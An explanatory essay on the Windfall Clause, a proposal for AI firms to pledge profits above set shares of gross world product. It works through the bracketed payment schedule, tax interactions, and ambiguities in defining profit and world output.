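# Windfall clauses tied to a share of gross world product: how the profit thresholds work, whether they will be reached and how firms could avoid them

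## What a windfall clause promises

A windfall clause is a binding promise by a company that develops artificial intelligence to give away part of its profits if they ever become enormous. The company makes the promise before it has any serious prospect of earning such sums, and it owes little or nothing unless it earns them. *The Windfall Clause* (O'Keefe, Cihon and colleagues, 2020), written at the Centre for the Governance of AI in Oxford, sets out the best-known version. It measures profits against gross world product (GWP), the sum of all countries' gross domestic products in a year, and treats an annual profit of about 1% of GWP or more as a windfall. With GWP at $120 trillion, the threshold is about $1.2 trillion.

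The promise is a contract, unlike a mission statement or a founder's declared intention to be generous. *The Windfall Clause* (O'Keefe, Flynn and colleagues, 2019), a short paper that preceded the 2020 report, calls the clause an *ex ante* commitment, meaning that it should be in force before any individual firm has a serious prospect of extreme profits. A firm that will probably never earn a trillion dollars a year gives up only a small chance of a large sum by signing, but one that already earns that much knows what signing would cost and has good reason to refuse. The 2020 report adds a political reason to act early, which is that people are more likely to agree on sensible terms in quiet times than after AI has made a few of them rich and the rest resentful.

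### Where the idea came from

The term "windfall clause" comes from *Superintelligence* (2014), a book by the philosopher Nick Bostrom about machines that far outstrip human intelligence. Bostrom proposes a "common good principle", under which people should develop superintelligence only for the benefit of all humanity and in line with widely shared ethical ideals. He suggests that a company could adopt a windfall clause to honour this principle while still making money. Profits up to a very high ceiling, "say, a trillion dollars annually", would go to shareholders and other claimants as usual. Any profits above the ceiling would go to all of humanity, evenly or by some other universal moral criterion.

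The book's ceiling is an absolute sum, and the trillion dollars is only an example. For countries, Bostrom suggested a proportion instead. States could agree that if any one state's GDP ever exceeds a very high fraction of the world's, such as 90%, everyone shares the excess. He expected the principle to start as a voluntary moral commitment and perhaps later become part of law and treaties, once someone had turned it into precise requirements that outsiders could verify.

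People at the Future of Humanity Institute, the Oxford research group that Bostrom directed, liked the idea but had done little with it because they did not know whether a company's directors could legally promise away money that would otherwise benefit shareholders. Cullen O'Keefe, an intern there in the summer of 2018, took up the question and concluded that they could. O'Keefe recounted this on a Future of Life Institute podcast, *Distributing the Benefits of AI via the Windfall Clause with Cullen O’Keefe* (2020), and added that the harder questions turned out to be about the clause's design and consequences. The short paper appeared in 2019. The full report followed in January 2020, with Peter Cihon, Ben Garfinkel, Carrick Flynn, Jade Leung and Allan Dafoe as co-authors. OpenAI helped fund the report, and O'Keefe had by then taken a policy research job there.

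Bostrom's fixed ceiling becomes a smaller share of the world economy as the economy grows. A trillion dollars is 0.83% of a $120 trillion economy. If output doubled, it would be 0.42%, and a profit of that size would seem less remarkable. Powerful AI might double output quickly, so O'Keefe and colleagues tied the threshold to GWP.

They also dropped the rule that everything above the ceiling goes to humanity. Under that rule, a firm's owners gain nothing from profit above the ceiling, whereas the report's design is meant to always leave a signatory better off for earning more. The signatory therefore gives up a rising share of its profit: 1% of the profit between 0.1% and 1% of GWP, 20% of the profit between 1% and 10%, and half of anything beyond. The six authors offer these figures as an illustration and a baseline for others to build on, and say the ideal schedule might look very different.

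### What the money is for

The report gives four public purposes for a windfall clause, the first of which is to address job losses. O'Keefe and colleagues do not predict mass unemployment and note that experts disagree about it. Their argument requires only a real chance that AI will one day do most work better and more cheaply than people can, leaving many unable to earn a living through no fault of their own. Poorer countries have a particular stake because they have usually relied on cheap labour to enter manufacturing, and automation could close that route. The 2019 paper suggests that the money might pay for retraining, or for useful activities that markets do not yet reward, such as community service.

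The second concern is concentrated wealth, which would remain even if everybody kept a job. Automation tends to shift a company's income from wages to owners, and ownership is already concentrated. The AI industry may also end up with very few firms, because large ones can spread the cost of data and computing over more uses. Concentration matters because an extra dollar helps a poor person more than a rich one, and because great fortunes bring political influence. Taxes could address some of this, but governments spend them mostly on their own citizens, while a firm can agree by contract to send money abroad. O'Keefe and colleagues count that as a main advantage of the clause. They say taxation might still be preferable overall, and they do not present the clause as a replacement for it.

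The remaining purposes are a smoother transition and a norm of sharing. Payments would act as a kind of insurance for people whose skills had lost their market value, and people who expect to gain from AI have less reason to support drastic or violent responses to it. As for the norm, many AI companies already claim to work for humanity, but critics dismiss much of this as "ethics washing". A contract that could one day cost hundreds of billions of dollars is harder to dismiss. Outsiders can also check whether a firm keeps to its terms, as O'Keefe pointed out on the podcast.

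All of these benefits except the norm depend on a single firm earning windfall profits. If GWP were $120 trillion and ten companies each earned 0.09% of it, each would make $108 billion and together they would make $1.08 trillion, perhaps alongside large job losses. Yet none would owe anything under the illustrative schedule. O'Keefe and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that unemployment and turbulence can occur without a windfall, and that cases in which a firm does cross the threshold may account for only a small portion of the expected trouble.

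Some hope that the clause would also slow a race between developers. In a 2019 talk, O'Keefe suggested that it could signal to countries that the gains from cooperating on AI outweigh those from racing. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) models rivals competing to deploy artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly an AI able to do most of the work that people do. In the model, each rival has reason to deploy before testing its system properly if the winner takes nearly everything, but not if the second to arrive can count on half the prize. The paper names the windfall clause as one way of sharing the prize.

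However, the 2020 design pays a fund for humanity, not the losing competitor, and a signatory earning 2% of GWP would still keep about nine-tenths of its pre-tax profit. Coming second would therefore be nearly as bad as without the clause, unless the loser cared a good deal about what the fund did.

In January 2020 O'Keefe and colleagues called a windfall "unlikely, but not implausible", and they designed the clause for a narrow set of improbable futures. They based this judgement more on uncertainty than on any forecast of profits. They cited surveys in which AI researchers put the chance of human-level AI within three decades at more than one in four, and they thought a few firms might collect most of the proceeds. On the podcast O'Keefe acknowledged that nobody really knew how much wealth such systems would create, and said that this was part of the case for a promise that scales with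 whatever happens.

### The terms of the promise

*Profit* here means pre-tax profit: what remains of a company's income after it has paid its staff, suppliers, lenders and other costs, but before it pays income tax. A firm with $500 billion of revenue and $300 billion of such costs has a pre-tax profit of $200 billion. Dividing that by a GWP of $120 trillion gives its *profit share of GWP*, in this case about 0.17%. The illustrative schedule has three thresholds, all stated as profit shares:

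| Profit share of GWP | Annual profit when GWP is $120 trillion | What happens there |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | $120 billion | The first threshold: the firm begins to owe something |
| 1% | $1.2 trillion | The windfall threshold: the rate rises steeply |
| 10% | $12 trillion | The highest rate begins |

The dollar thresholds rise and fall with GWP. If GWP grew to $150 trillion, the first threshold would be $150 billion and the windfall threshold would be $1.5 trillion. Even the most profitable company's profits are several hundred billion dollars short of 1% of world output, according to the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on risks from advanced technology.

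The schedule works like an income tax with brackets. Suppose a country takes nothing from the first $10,000 of a person's income, 20% of the next $40,000 and 40% of everything above $50,000. Somebody who earns $60,000 owes nothing on the first slice, $8,000 on the second and $4,000 on the third, for a total of $12,000. Their *marginal rate*, the share owed on each additional dollar, is 40%, but their *average rate*, the total owed divided by total income, is only 20%. Crossing into a higher bracket never raises the tax on the dollars below it, and a pay rise always leaves the earner with more. The same is true of a windfall clause with brackets. A firm whose profit just passes 1% of GWP owes 20% of the profit above that line, but its average rate stays close to 1% and climbs slowly as profit grows.

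A firm that has agreed to a clause is a *signatory*. The 2020 report defines "firm" broadly enough to include universities, groups of researchers and even nations, though bodies that make no profit would need a different measure. In practice the report deals with private corporations, which lead AI development and whose duties to shareholders raise the legal question that O'Keefe began with.

The *distributor* is the body that receives the money and spends it or passes it on. It is also the other party to the contract, which matters because if the firm made its promise to "humanity" at large, nobody would be in an obvious position to demand payment.

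O'Keefe and colleagues leave most of the distributor's design open. They want it to do as much good as possible per dollar, resist capture by insiders, give the people it serves a say, and remain acceptable to the companies that pay. These aims can conflict, since one way to win companies over is to let them influence the spending. They also ask, without settling the matter, whether each country should get an equal share, whether the money should be allocated by population, and whether poorer states should get more of it or get it sooner. They sketch three possible funds in an appendix.

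### Whether anyone has signed

No AI company appears to have signed a windfall clause. When O'Keefe gave the 2019 talk, the Oxford group had pitched the idea informally in a few places, to generally positive reactions, but had held no formal negotiations. In May 2020 AABoyles (2020) posted *Will Any Major AI Company Commit to an AI Windfall Clause* on the forecasting site Metaculus, inviting predictions on whether one would do so by 2025. The 121 forecasters who took part put the final chance at 1%, and the question resolved as "No" in February 2025.

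The evidence since then is less direct. In the race model of December 2025, the clause is still a suggestion by O'Keefe and colleagues, with no example of one in use. In October 2026, Pollard and Grantham-Philips (2026) reviewed the leading companies' proposals for sharing their wealth in *Ahead of massive IPOs, AI companies are sketching plans*. They reported pledges of shares, charitable grants and an idea for a public investment fund, but no contract requiring payment at a given level of profit. Some of the newer pledges are also not binding, as a windfall clause must be. Canelakes (2026), in *'Voluntary, revocable'*, uses those two words to describe the promise by Anthropic's founders to give away most of their fortunes.

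A company could have signed a windfall clause in private, but it would have given up most of the benefits that O'Keefe and colleagues cite as reasons to sign: goodwill among customers, an advantage in recruiting researchers, and gentler treatment by governments.

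## How the payment schedule works

Under the illustrative schedule, a signatory's payment for a year depends only on its profit and GWP that year. In the table below, *s* is the firm's profit and *p* is its payment, both as percentages of GWP.

| Profit share *s* | Marginal rate | Payment *p* |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 0.1 | 0% | 0 |
| 0.1 to 1 | 1% | 0.01 × (*s* − 0.1) |
| 1 to 10 | 20% | 0.009 + 0.2 × (*s* − 1) |
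| Above 10 | 50% | 1.809 + 0.5 × (*s* − 10) |

Each constant is what the firm owes on the brackets it has already filled. The 1% bracket is 0.9 points wide, and 1% of 0.9 is 0.009. The 20% bracket is 9 points wide, so it adds 1.8, for a total of 1.809.

O’Keefe and colleagues give the example of a firm with a profit share of 2%. It owes nothing on the first 0.1 points, 0.009 on the next 0.9 and 0.2 on the last full point, for a total of 0.209% of GWP. Dividing 0.209 by 2 gives an average rate of 10.45%. The same steps produce these figures when GWP is $120 trillion:

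| Profit share of GWP | Annual profit | Payment as a share of GWP | Payment in dollars | Average rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | $240 billion | 0.001% | $1.2 billion | 0.50% |
| 1% | $1.2 trillion | 0.009% | $10.8 billion | 0.90% |
| 2% | $2.4 trillion | 0.209% | $250.8 billion | 10.45% |
| 5% | $6 trillion | 0.809% | $970.8 billion | 16.18% |
| 10% | $12 trillion | 1.809% | $2.17 trillion | 18.09% |
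| 20% | $24 trillion | 6.809% | $8.17 trillion | 34.05% |

Nearly all the money comes from profit above the windfall threshold. When a firm's profit doubles from 1% to 2% of GWP, its payment grows about 23-fold. The average rate stays below 20% throughout the 20% bracket and never reaches 50%. Even a firm whose profit equalled GWP would owe 46.8% of it.

The report's main worked example is set in 2060, close to the date by which AI researchers in an earlier survey expected machines to outperform people at all economically relevant work. A signatory earns $5 trillion in a world economy of $268 trillion, both in 2010 dollars. It owes:

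- nothing on the first $268 billion;
- 1% of the next $2.412 trillion, which is $24.12 billion;
- 20% of the remaining $2.32 trillion, which is $464 billion.

The firm would owe a total of $488.12 billion, or 9.8% of its $5 trillion profit. O'Keefe and colleagues chose that profit figure only for ease of illustration. They based the $268 trillion figure for gross world product on an OECD projection and assumed, for simplicity, that advanced AI would not change it.

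### Six requirements

O'Keefe and colleagues wanted any schedule to meet six requirements, and they checked their own against each.

| Requirement | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Transparency | Outsiders can easily tell whether a firm has paid what it owes |
| Scale-sensitivity | The sum owed depends on the size of the world economy at the time |
| Adequacy | The sum is in proportion to the problems it should address |
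| Pre-windfall commitment | A firm owes small sums before its profits reach windfall levels |
| Incentive alignment | A firm always gains by earning more |
| Competitiveness | A signatory can hold its own against firms that have not signed |

The schedule is transparent because anyone with a firm's accounts and an estimate of GWP can work out the payment in a minute, and most people know brackets from income tax. A continuously rising rate would remove the steps, but fewer people could follow it. Simplicity also helps legally, because courts more readily enforce a contract with clear terms. Disputes are more likely over the two inputs, profit and GWP, than over the arithmetic.

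Because the clause measures profit against GWP, growth in the world economy can sharply reduce what a firm owes. Suppose that AI doubled world output in the 2060 example to $536 trillion while the firm still earned $5 trillion. Its profit would fall to 0.93% of GWP, just under the windfall threshold, and its payment would fall from $488 billion to about $45 billion. This fits the idea that a windfall is relative, but the firm would be as rich as before, while people who had lost their jobs to AI would receive about one-eleventh as much from the clause.

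Whether the payments would be enough is harder to judge. O'Keefe and colleagues note that $488 billion is more than Americans gave to charity in 2018 and about a tenth of the US federal budget for 2019. But divided among the roughly eight billion people now alive, the payment due would be a little over $1 each at a profit share of 1%, about $30 at 2% and about $270 at 10%. Such sums could do a great deal for the poorest people if the distributor concentrated the money on them, but they could not replace lost wages across the world. The report's lower standard is that the payments should significantly reduce the problems, with governments and others doing the rest.

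### Why small payments start early

The 1% bracket raises very little money. O'Keefe and colleagues included it mainly as a rehearsal. It gets the firm used to calculating and paying, lets outsiders see whether the arrangement works, and gives the distributor a reason to set up its procedures before hundreds of billions of dollars arrive. People are also more likely to negotiate those procedures on their merits while there is little money to fight over.

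The legal reason is that American courts can treat partial performance (carrying out part of an agreement) as evidence that a party intended the agreement to be binding. A firm that had paid under the clause for several years would find it hard to argue, once large payments came due, that the clause was only a statement of good intentions.

Early payments may also make the clause easier to enforce. If the distributor gives the firm something in return, such as publicity for its generosity, the clause is an ordinary contract. Otherwise, it is a promise of a gift, which courts often refuse to enforce. They are more willing to enforce promises to charities, but California and New York still require that somebody has acted on the promise. O'Keefe and colleagues think setting up a distributor would meet this requirement. A distributor that had already used the first few payments to hire staff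 and start programmes would have an even stronger case.

The time a distributor has to practice with smaller payments depends on how fast the firm's profits grow. O'Keefe and colleagues think a firm is unlikely to jump straight from owing nothing to the 20% bracket. To cross the 1% bracket, its profits must rise tenfold as a share of gross world product. That takes a little over three years if the share doubles annually, and between five and six if it grows by half each year. A distributor could learn a good deal in that time, but three years is not long to build an institution that can spend $250 billion a year well.

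The report is inconsistent about whether any company had already entered the 1% bracket. It states that no firm was profitable enough to owe anything, but elsewhere it puts the 2018 profit of Saudi Aramco, the state-owned oil company, at about $111 billion, or 0.129% of that year's GWP. On those figures, Aramco would have owed roughly $250 million if it had signed. Apple, the next most profitable company, was at about 0.06% and would have owed nothing.

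Starting early has a cost, which the report acknowledges: some firms may be less willing to sign if they could owe money fairly soon.

### Why the total never jumps

When a firm's profits pass 1% of GWP, the marginal rate rises from 1% to 20%. The higher rate applies only to profits above that threshold, so the total owed does not jump. For example, a firm that earns exactly $1.2 trillion when GWP is $120 trillion owes $10.8 billion. If it earns another $1 billion, it owes $200 million of that and keeps $800 million. Just below the threshold, it would have kept $990 million of an extra $1 billion, so it still gains from growing, but less than before.

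Suppose instead that the contract used a cruder rule, under which a firm owes 1% of its *whole* profit up to the threshold and 20% of its whole profit above it. At a profit of $1.2 trillion, the firm owes $12 billion and keeps $1,188 billion. Another $1 billion of profit takes it past the threshold, so it owes $240.2 billion and keeps $960.8 billion. The extra billion has cost the owners $227.2 billion, and the firm would have to earn $1,485 billion in total to keep $1,188 billion again.

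Under the cruder rule, a firm would have a strong incentive to keep its profit just below the line, for instance by buying equipment it did not need. O'Keefe and colleagues avoided a jump in the total payment for that reason. They add that when the total rises smoothly, a firm has no obvious point at which to start evading the clause.

The jump in the marginal rate still has some effect on behaviour. Ignoring other taxes, a dollar of pointless spending costs the owners 99 cents in the 1% bracket but only 80 cents in the 20% bracket, so they have less reason to avoid waste. Firms with uneven profits also owe more. A firm that earns 2% of GWP in one year and nothing in the next owes $250.8 billion over the two years, while one that earns 1% in both owes $21.6 billion. A signatory would therefore want to spread its profit evenly over time or, if the contract allowed it, across several companies.

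### Where the rates come from

The 1% rate resembles ordinary corporate giving. A typical company in the Fortune 500, a list of the largest American firms, gives away about 1% of its pre-tax profit. A firm in the 1% bracket would owe slightly less than that, at most 0.9% of its total profit, because the rate applies only to profit above the first threshold. A company that already gives 1% would owe this on top of its existing donations, unless the contract counted them toward the obligation.

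The 20% rate is a little below the US federal tax on corporate profits, which was 21% when the report came out, and below the average corporate tax rate worldwide. O'Keefe and colleagues describe the obligation on a firm with windfall profits as rising gradually towards "a second layer of taxation".

"The Windfall Clause" discusses the 50% rate in less detail because it treats a firm reaching that bracket as hard to imagine. Even with a generous profit margin of 20%, a firm would need revenue equal to half of GWP to get there. A firm that large would have few rivals left to lose ground to, and it could still invest half of each additional dollar of profit.

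These comparisons show that the rates are of a familiar size, which should make them easier to propose to a board of directors. But they are weak evidence that the rates are right, because they don't show whether 20% would raise enough money or whether 30% would do more harm than good. O'Keefe and colleagues ask for help from specialists in corporate finance and in optimal tax theory, the branch of economics that weighs the revenue from a tax against the activity it discourages.

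The comparison with tax also supports O'Keefe and colleagues' claim that signatories would remain competitive. Large obligations fall only on firms that are already extremely successful, with profits above 1% of GWP. This is reassuring if a signatory's rivals are much smaller, but less so if a rival of similar size has not signed. If both firms had profits equal to 2% of GWP, the signatory would have $251 billion a year less to invest than its rival. O'Keefe and colleagues expect the clause to affect investment much as a higher corporate tax rate would. They cite several studies in which higher rates reduced investment, though economists disagree about how much.

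### The burden on top of corporate tax

A signatory would also pay corporate tax, and its combined burden depends on whether it can deduct the clause payment from its taxable income. A firm with a profit of $2.4 trillion, or 2% of GWP, would owe $250.8 billion under the clause. If it cannot deduct that payment, a 21% tax on its whole profit comes to $504 billion, and the firm pays $754.8 billion in total, or 31.5% of its profit. If it can deduct the full payment, it pays tax on only $2,149.2 billion. The tax falls to $451.3 billion and the total to $702.1 billion, or 29.3% of its profit. The government in effect covers $52.7 billion of the donation through lower tax receipts.

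US law now falls between these cases. For tax years that begin after 2025, a corporation can deduct only the part of its charitable gifts that falls between a new floor of 1% of its taxable income and the existing ceiling of 10% (Quesenberry and Tucker, 2025, *Navigating the New 1 Percent Floor On Corporate Charitable Deductions*).

The statute's wording leaves the maximum deduction unclear. On one reading, a firm that gives 11% of its income loses the first 1% and deducts the other 10%. On another, it can deduct only gifts between the 1% floor and the 10% ceiling, or at most 9% of its income. According to KPMG's *JCT general explanation of “One Big Beautiful Bill” (“Bluebook”)* (2026), the staff of Congress's Joint Committee on Taxation endorsed the 9% limit in May 2026 but acknowledged that the statute may need a correction to reflect that intent.

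The table below shows the clause payment plus a 21% tax as a percentage of profit. It treats pre-tax profit as taxable income and leaves out state and foreign taxes. The last column uses the 9% limit and assumes the firm makes no other gifts.

| Profit share of GWP | Payment not deductible | Payment fully deductible | Current US limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 21.9% | 21.7% | 21.9% |
| 2% | 31.5% | 29.3% | 29.6% |
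| 5% | 37.2% | 33.8% | 35.3% |
| 10% | 39.1% | 35.3% | 37.2% |
| 20% | 55.0% | 47.9% | 53.2% |

Under the new floor, a firm in the 1% bracket could deduct nothing unless it also made other gifts, because it owes at most 0.9% of its profit. Once a firm's profit passes 1.91% of gross world product, or about $2.3 trillion, its payment exceeds the ceiling of 10% of profit, and the firm can't deduct the excess that year. It can carry the excess forward for up to five years, but each year's new gifts use up the allowance first, so a firm with large windfall profits every year would probably never get to deduct it.

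The deduction also depends on who receives the money. It covers gifts to American charities, government bodies and certain other organisations, so a distributor based abroad to serve the whole world might not qualify. The firm might instead argue that the payment is a business expense. Bloomberg Government's *New Corporate Charitable Donation Rule Is a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) advises companies to check whether payments they used to treat as charitable could count as ordinary and necessary expenses, which are not subject to the percentage limits. A signatory could cite the goodwill and easier recruitment it expected from signing, but it is far from certain that the tax authorities would accept this argument for a donation of $250 billion.

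Even if a signatory could not deduct its clause payments from its taxable income, it would gain from earning more. In the 50% bracket, it would pay 50 cents of each additional dollar under the clause and 21 cents in federal tax, and keep 29 cents. State and foreign taxes would reduce the 29 cents, and a special tax on AI profits could eliminate it.

O'Keefe and colleagues left taxes out of the schedule because of the legal and economic complexity. They tentatively suggest that a well-designed, widely accepted global windfall tax should replace the clause payment, but that a poorly designed national one should not. Since that distinction would be very hard to write into a contract in advance, they propose that a signatory could petition an independent body to decide whether a particular tax should replace the payment.

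## What counts as profit and as world output

A signatory and its distributor could agree on every rate in the schedule and still disagree about how much the signatory owes, because profit and world output each have more than one reasonable definition.

### Why the threshold moves with the economy

A threshold fixed in dollars, such as Bostrom's $1 trillion, becomes a smaller share of world output as the economy grows, which is why O'Keefe and colleagues tied theirs to GWP. A price index could correct a fixed threshold for inflation, but not for real growth.

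Under the illustrative schedule, the same profit therefore leads to different payments in economies of different sizes. For a firm that earns $2.4 trillion:

| GWP | Profit share of GWP | Payment |
|---|---|---|
| $100 trillion | 2.4% | $289.0 billion |
| $120 trillion | 2.0% | $250.8 billion |
| $150 trillion | 1.6% | $193.5 billion |
| $240 trillion | 1.0% | $21.6 billion |

If the thresholds stayed at the dollar values they have when GWP is $120 trillion, the firm would owe $250.8 billion in every row.

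For a firm in the 20% bracket, each extra $1 trillion of GWP reduces the payment by $1.91 billion, wherever in the bracket its profit falls. It raises the first threshold by $1 billion and the windfall threshold by $10 billion. The firm therefore pays the 20% rate on $10 billion less profit, which saves it $2 billion, and the 1% rate on $9 billion more, which costs it $90 million. A $1 trillion disagreement about the size of the world economy would therefore change the payment by the same $1.91 billion.

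As the first row shows, if a war or a depression shrank GWP to $100 trillion and the firm's profit held up, the firm would owe more. That seems right if the aim is to share a windfall with people who have become poorer, but a board might not expect it. A fixed threshold is also more certain, because under the relative schedule a firm doesn't know exactly where its thresholds lie until statisticians have estimated output for the year.

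### Profit before and after tax

The 2020 report defines profit as income before income taxes. Yet its figure for Saudi Aramco in 2018, $111 billion or 0.129% of GWP, is a profit after tax. Saudi Aramco's *Consolidated Financial Statements for the Year Ended December 31, 2018* show income of $212.8 billion before income taxes and $111.1 billion after them. The report's figure for Apple is also after tax, according to Apple's *Q4 FY18 Consolidated Financial Statements* (2018). Dividing each by the report's own figure for 2018 GWP, about $85.8 trillion, gives:

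| Firm | Pre-tax profit | Share of GWP | After-tax profit | Share of GWP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Saudi Aramco | $212.8 billion | 0.248% | $111.1 billion | 0.129% |
| Apple | $72.9 billion | 0.085% | $59.5 billion | 0.069% |

On the report's definition, Aramco was well inside the 1% bracket and would have owed about $1.27 billion, five times what it would have owed on its after-tax profit. Apple would have owed nothing on either measure. The report puts Apple's profit at about 0.06% of gross world product, which is slightly low even for its after-tax profit. Apple's financial year ended on 29 September 2018, so its profit and the world output figure cover slightly different twelve-month periods.

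The gap between the two definitions would be far larger for a firm with a windfall. A firm that earns $2.4 trillion before tax and pays 21% in tax has $1.896 trillion left. If the schedule applied to profit after tax, the firm would owe $150 billion instead of $250.8 billion.

Profit could reasonably be measured before or after tax. A pre-tax measure treats firms in high-tax and low-tax countries alike, and it keeps the distributor's income from falling when a government raises corporate tax. An after-tax measure is closer to what the owners have available to give. Aramco paid 48% of its pre-tax profit in income tax, and a pre-tax clause would charge it as if it had kept that money. The pre-tax definition fits O'Keefe and colleagues' schedule better, because they set their rates by comparison with pre-tax giving and with corporate tax rates.

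"Before tax" is also ambiguous. Aramco deducted another $55.6 billion of royalties, excise and other taxes as operating costs when calculating its pre-tax profit. Adding them back would raise its share of GWP to 0.31%. Similarly, if a government taxed an AI signatory's profits, the clause payment would stay the same, but a tax on the firm's revenue or its use of computing power would reduce its pre-tax profit and therefore the payment.

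It may also be unclear whether profit is measured before or after the clause payment. Companies normally record donations as an expense, which lowers their pre-tax profit. If the contract used the pre-tax figure in the accounts, the payment would therefore reduce the profit used to calculate it. The firm with $2.4 trillion in profit would then owe $209 billion, because its reported profit would be $2,191 billion and the schedule charges $209 billion on that amount. The effective rate would be 16.7% in the 20% bracket and 33.3% in the 50% bracket. The contract could prevent this by defining profit as income before income taxes and before any payment under the clause. Without that definition, the two sides could dispute $41.8 billion a year.

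### Gains on shares in other companies

Pre-tax profit can also include *unrealized gains*, which are increases in the value of assets that a firm has not sold. Under American accounting rules, a company that owns a minority stake in another business usually records changes in the stake's value in its own income. If the business is private, the company often records the change when the business raises money. Suppose a company records its stake in an AI developer at $10 billion, and new investors then buy similar shares at twice the price. The company adds $10 billion to its pre-tax profit, although it has received no cash.

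Alphabet, Google's parent company, owns stakes in the AI developer Anthropic and in the rocket company SpaceX. In the third quarter of 2025, Alphabet (2025) reported $12.8 billion of other income, mainly from unrealized gains on shares that do not trade on a public market. The sums then became much larger. Alphabet's *Form 10-Q* (2026), a quarterly filing with the US securities regulator, gives these figures for the first half of 2026:

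| Item | First half of 2026 |
|---|---|
| Operating income (from running the business) | $80.5 billion |
| Other income, nearly all from gains on securities | $135.7 billion |
| Pre-tax profit | $216.2 billion |

More than three-fifths of the pre-tax profit therefore came from outside the company's operations. In the second quarter, other income made up $98 billion of the $138.8 billion pre-tax profit. Fortune (2026) attributed most of that quarter's gains to AI investments, mainly Anthropic and SpaceX, but could not tell how much came from each. Alphabet had realized some of the gains by selling investments.

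They also partly reversed. In the third quarter, Alphabet had a net loss of $8.66 billion on its shareholdings, according to Xinhua's *Alphabet reports rising Q3 revenue, falling net income* (2026). Its net income fell 24% from a year earlier, even though operating income rose 30%.

Gains of $136 billion would add less than $1.4 billion to the payment in the 1% bracket, but $27 billion in the 20% bracket. A firm in the higher bracket could therefore owe a large sum on gains it later loses. Take a firm that earns $1.2 trillion from its operations in each of two years, with GWP at $120 trillion. Its investments gain $500 billion in the first year and lose it all in the second. It owes $110.8 billion for the first year and $5.8 billion for the second, or $116.6 billion in total. Without the investments it would have owed $21.6 billion, so it pays an extra $95 billion even though its investments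 made no net gain over the two years.

A more basic objection to counting such gains is that GDP measures what people produce in a year, and a rise in the price of an existing share is not production. Profit from selling AI services is part of world output, so dividing it by GWP gives its share of that output. Unrealized gains would add to the profit figure but not to GWP. Counting them may also lead to double payment, since Anthropic's value reflects the profits that investors expect it to earn. If Alphabet and Anthropic had both signed, Alphabet would pay when investors raised their expectations, and Anthropic would pay again when it earned the profits.

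Leaving out all investment gains would exclude too much, because a company can make a fortune from AI by owning part of a successful developer that has not signed a windfall clause. A reasonable compromise is to count a gain only when the firm sells the shares. The firm would then have cash to pay with, and would owe nothing for a temporary rise in the share price. But it could choose when to sell, and might never sell.

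The contract would also need to name an accounting standard. Aramco reports under international standards, which let a company record changes in the value of some shareholdings outside its profit. In 2018 it recorded a $216 million fall in certain equity investments that way, while a $158 million rise in other investments counted toward profit. Two signatories with identical stakes could therefore owe different amounts. Standards can also change after a clause is signed. Under an American rule that took effect for public companies in 2018, most of these gains count toward profit, so a clause signed in 2017 would have had its definition of profit changed within a year. O’Keefe and colleagues thought their short definition was enough for an introductory report, but expected that accounting methods would need more work.

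### Profit that has nothing to do with AI

The schedule counts all of a signatory's profit, whatever its source, but the clause is meant for a narrower kind. In the 2019 paper, O'Keefe and colleagues described a windfall as profit that a firm could not earn without advances in AI that transform the economy. Aramco's oil profits do not fit that description, yet the 1% rate would apply to them.

For an established technology company, the difference could be large. Suppose a firm earns $400 billion from older businesses and $1 trillion from advanced AI when GWP is $120 trillion. Under the schedule, it would owe $50.8 billion on the total. If only the AI profit counted, it would stay below the windfall threshold and owe $8.8 billion. A new company with the same AI profit and no older business would owe $8.8 billion in either case. The established firm could fairly complain that it was paying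 $42 billion more for the same success in AI.

But separating the two kinds of profit would be very hard. Google Search, together with the "other" revenue reported in the same line, brought in $63.35 billion of Alphabet's $127.58 billion revenue in the third quarter of 2026. The search business is much older than today's AI systems, but Xinhua reported that chief executive Sundar Pichai credited AI investments with driving growth in search queries. To work out how much of the profit from search now comes from AI, Alphabet would have to compare its results with those of an imaginary Google that had not adopted the technology. It would have an incentive to overestimate the imaginary company's profit, because that would reduce the amount attributed to AI.

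The schedule counts all profits, probably to avoid that argument. Instead, the size of the threshold partly separates windfall profits from ordinary ones. O'Keefe and colleagues found no firm in history with profits above 1% of GWP, so a firm that reached that level would very likely owe its success to something new. Below that level the rate is only 1%, so charging the wrong kind of profit does little harm.

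A contract could also subtract a baseline. If a firm's profits were 0.3% of GWP when it signed, the clause might apply only to profits above 0.3% of GWP. That would protect older businesses without anyone having to trace the source of each dollar. It would also exempt any AI profits the firm was already earning, and the baseline would become harder to justify as the older businesses declined.

### Two sizes for the world economy

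To add up the output of different countries, statisticians must convert it into one currency. They can use market exchange rates, the rates at which banks trade currencies, or *purchasing power parity* (PPP), which corrects for differences in prices between countries. If a haircut costs $30 in Chicago and the equivalent of $3 in Delhi, the Delhi haircut adds a tenth as much to world output as the Chicago one at market rates, but the same amount at PPP.

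Since many prices are lower in poorer countries, PPP makes the world economy look much bigger. World output is now roughly $120 trillion at market rates and somewhat more than $200 trillion at PPP. With $210 trillion as a round figure for the second, a profit of $2.4 trillion gives:

| Measure of GWP | Profit share | Payment |
|---|---|---|
| Market exchange rates, $120 trillion | 2.00% | $250.8 billion |
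| PPP, $210 trillion | 1.14% | $78.9 billion |

The choice of measure of world output moves the windfall threshold from $1.2 trillion to $2.1 trillion and changes the payment by $172 billion. The choice between pre-tax and after-tax profit changes the payment by less.

O'Keefe and colleagues do not say which measure of world output they intend. Their 2018 figure comes from a World Bank series in current US dollars, converted at market exchange rates. Their 2060 figure of $268 trillion comes from an OECD long-term forecast, and they say only that it is in 2010 dollars. The OECD normally publishes these forecasts in PPP dollars, so the report almost certainly uses market rates for its real firms and PPP for its main worked example.

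Correcting the example would raise the payment. If the ratio between the two measures were the same in 2060 as it is now, $268 trillion at PPP would be about $153 trillion at market rates. The $5 trillion profit would be 3.3% of GWP instead of 1.9%, and the firm would owe about $708 billion instead of $488 billion. The difference would probably be smaller, because prices in poorer countries tend to rise toward those in rich countries as the poorer countries grow richer.

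Market rates are the better choice for the clause. The firm earns its profit in money that it can exchange at market rates, and the distributor receives the same money. Local prices matter when the distributor decides where to spend it, since a dollar buys more in Delhi than in Chicago, but they don't change how many dollars the firm has. PPP estimates also rely on international price surveys that take place only every few years. When the World Bank brought in new survey results in 2007, its PPP estimate of China's economy fell by about 40%.

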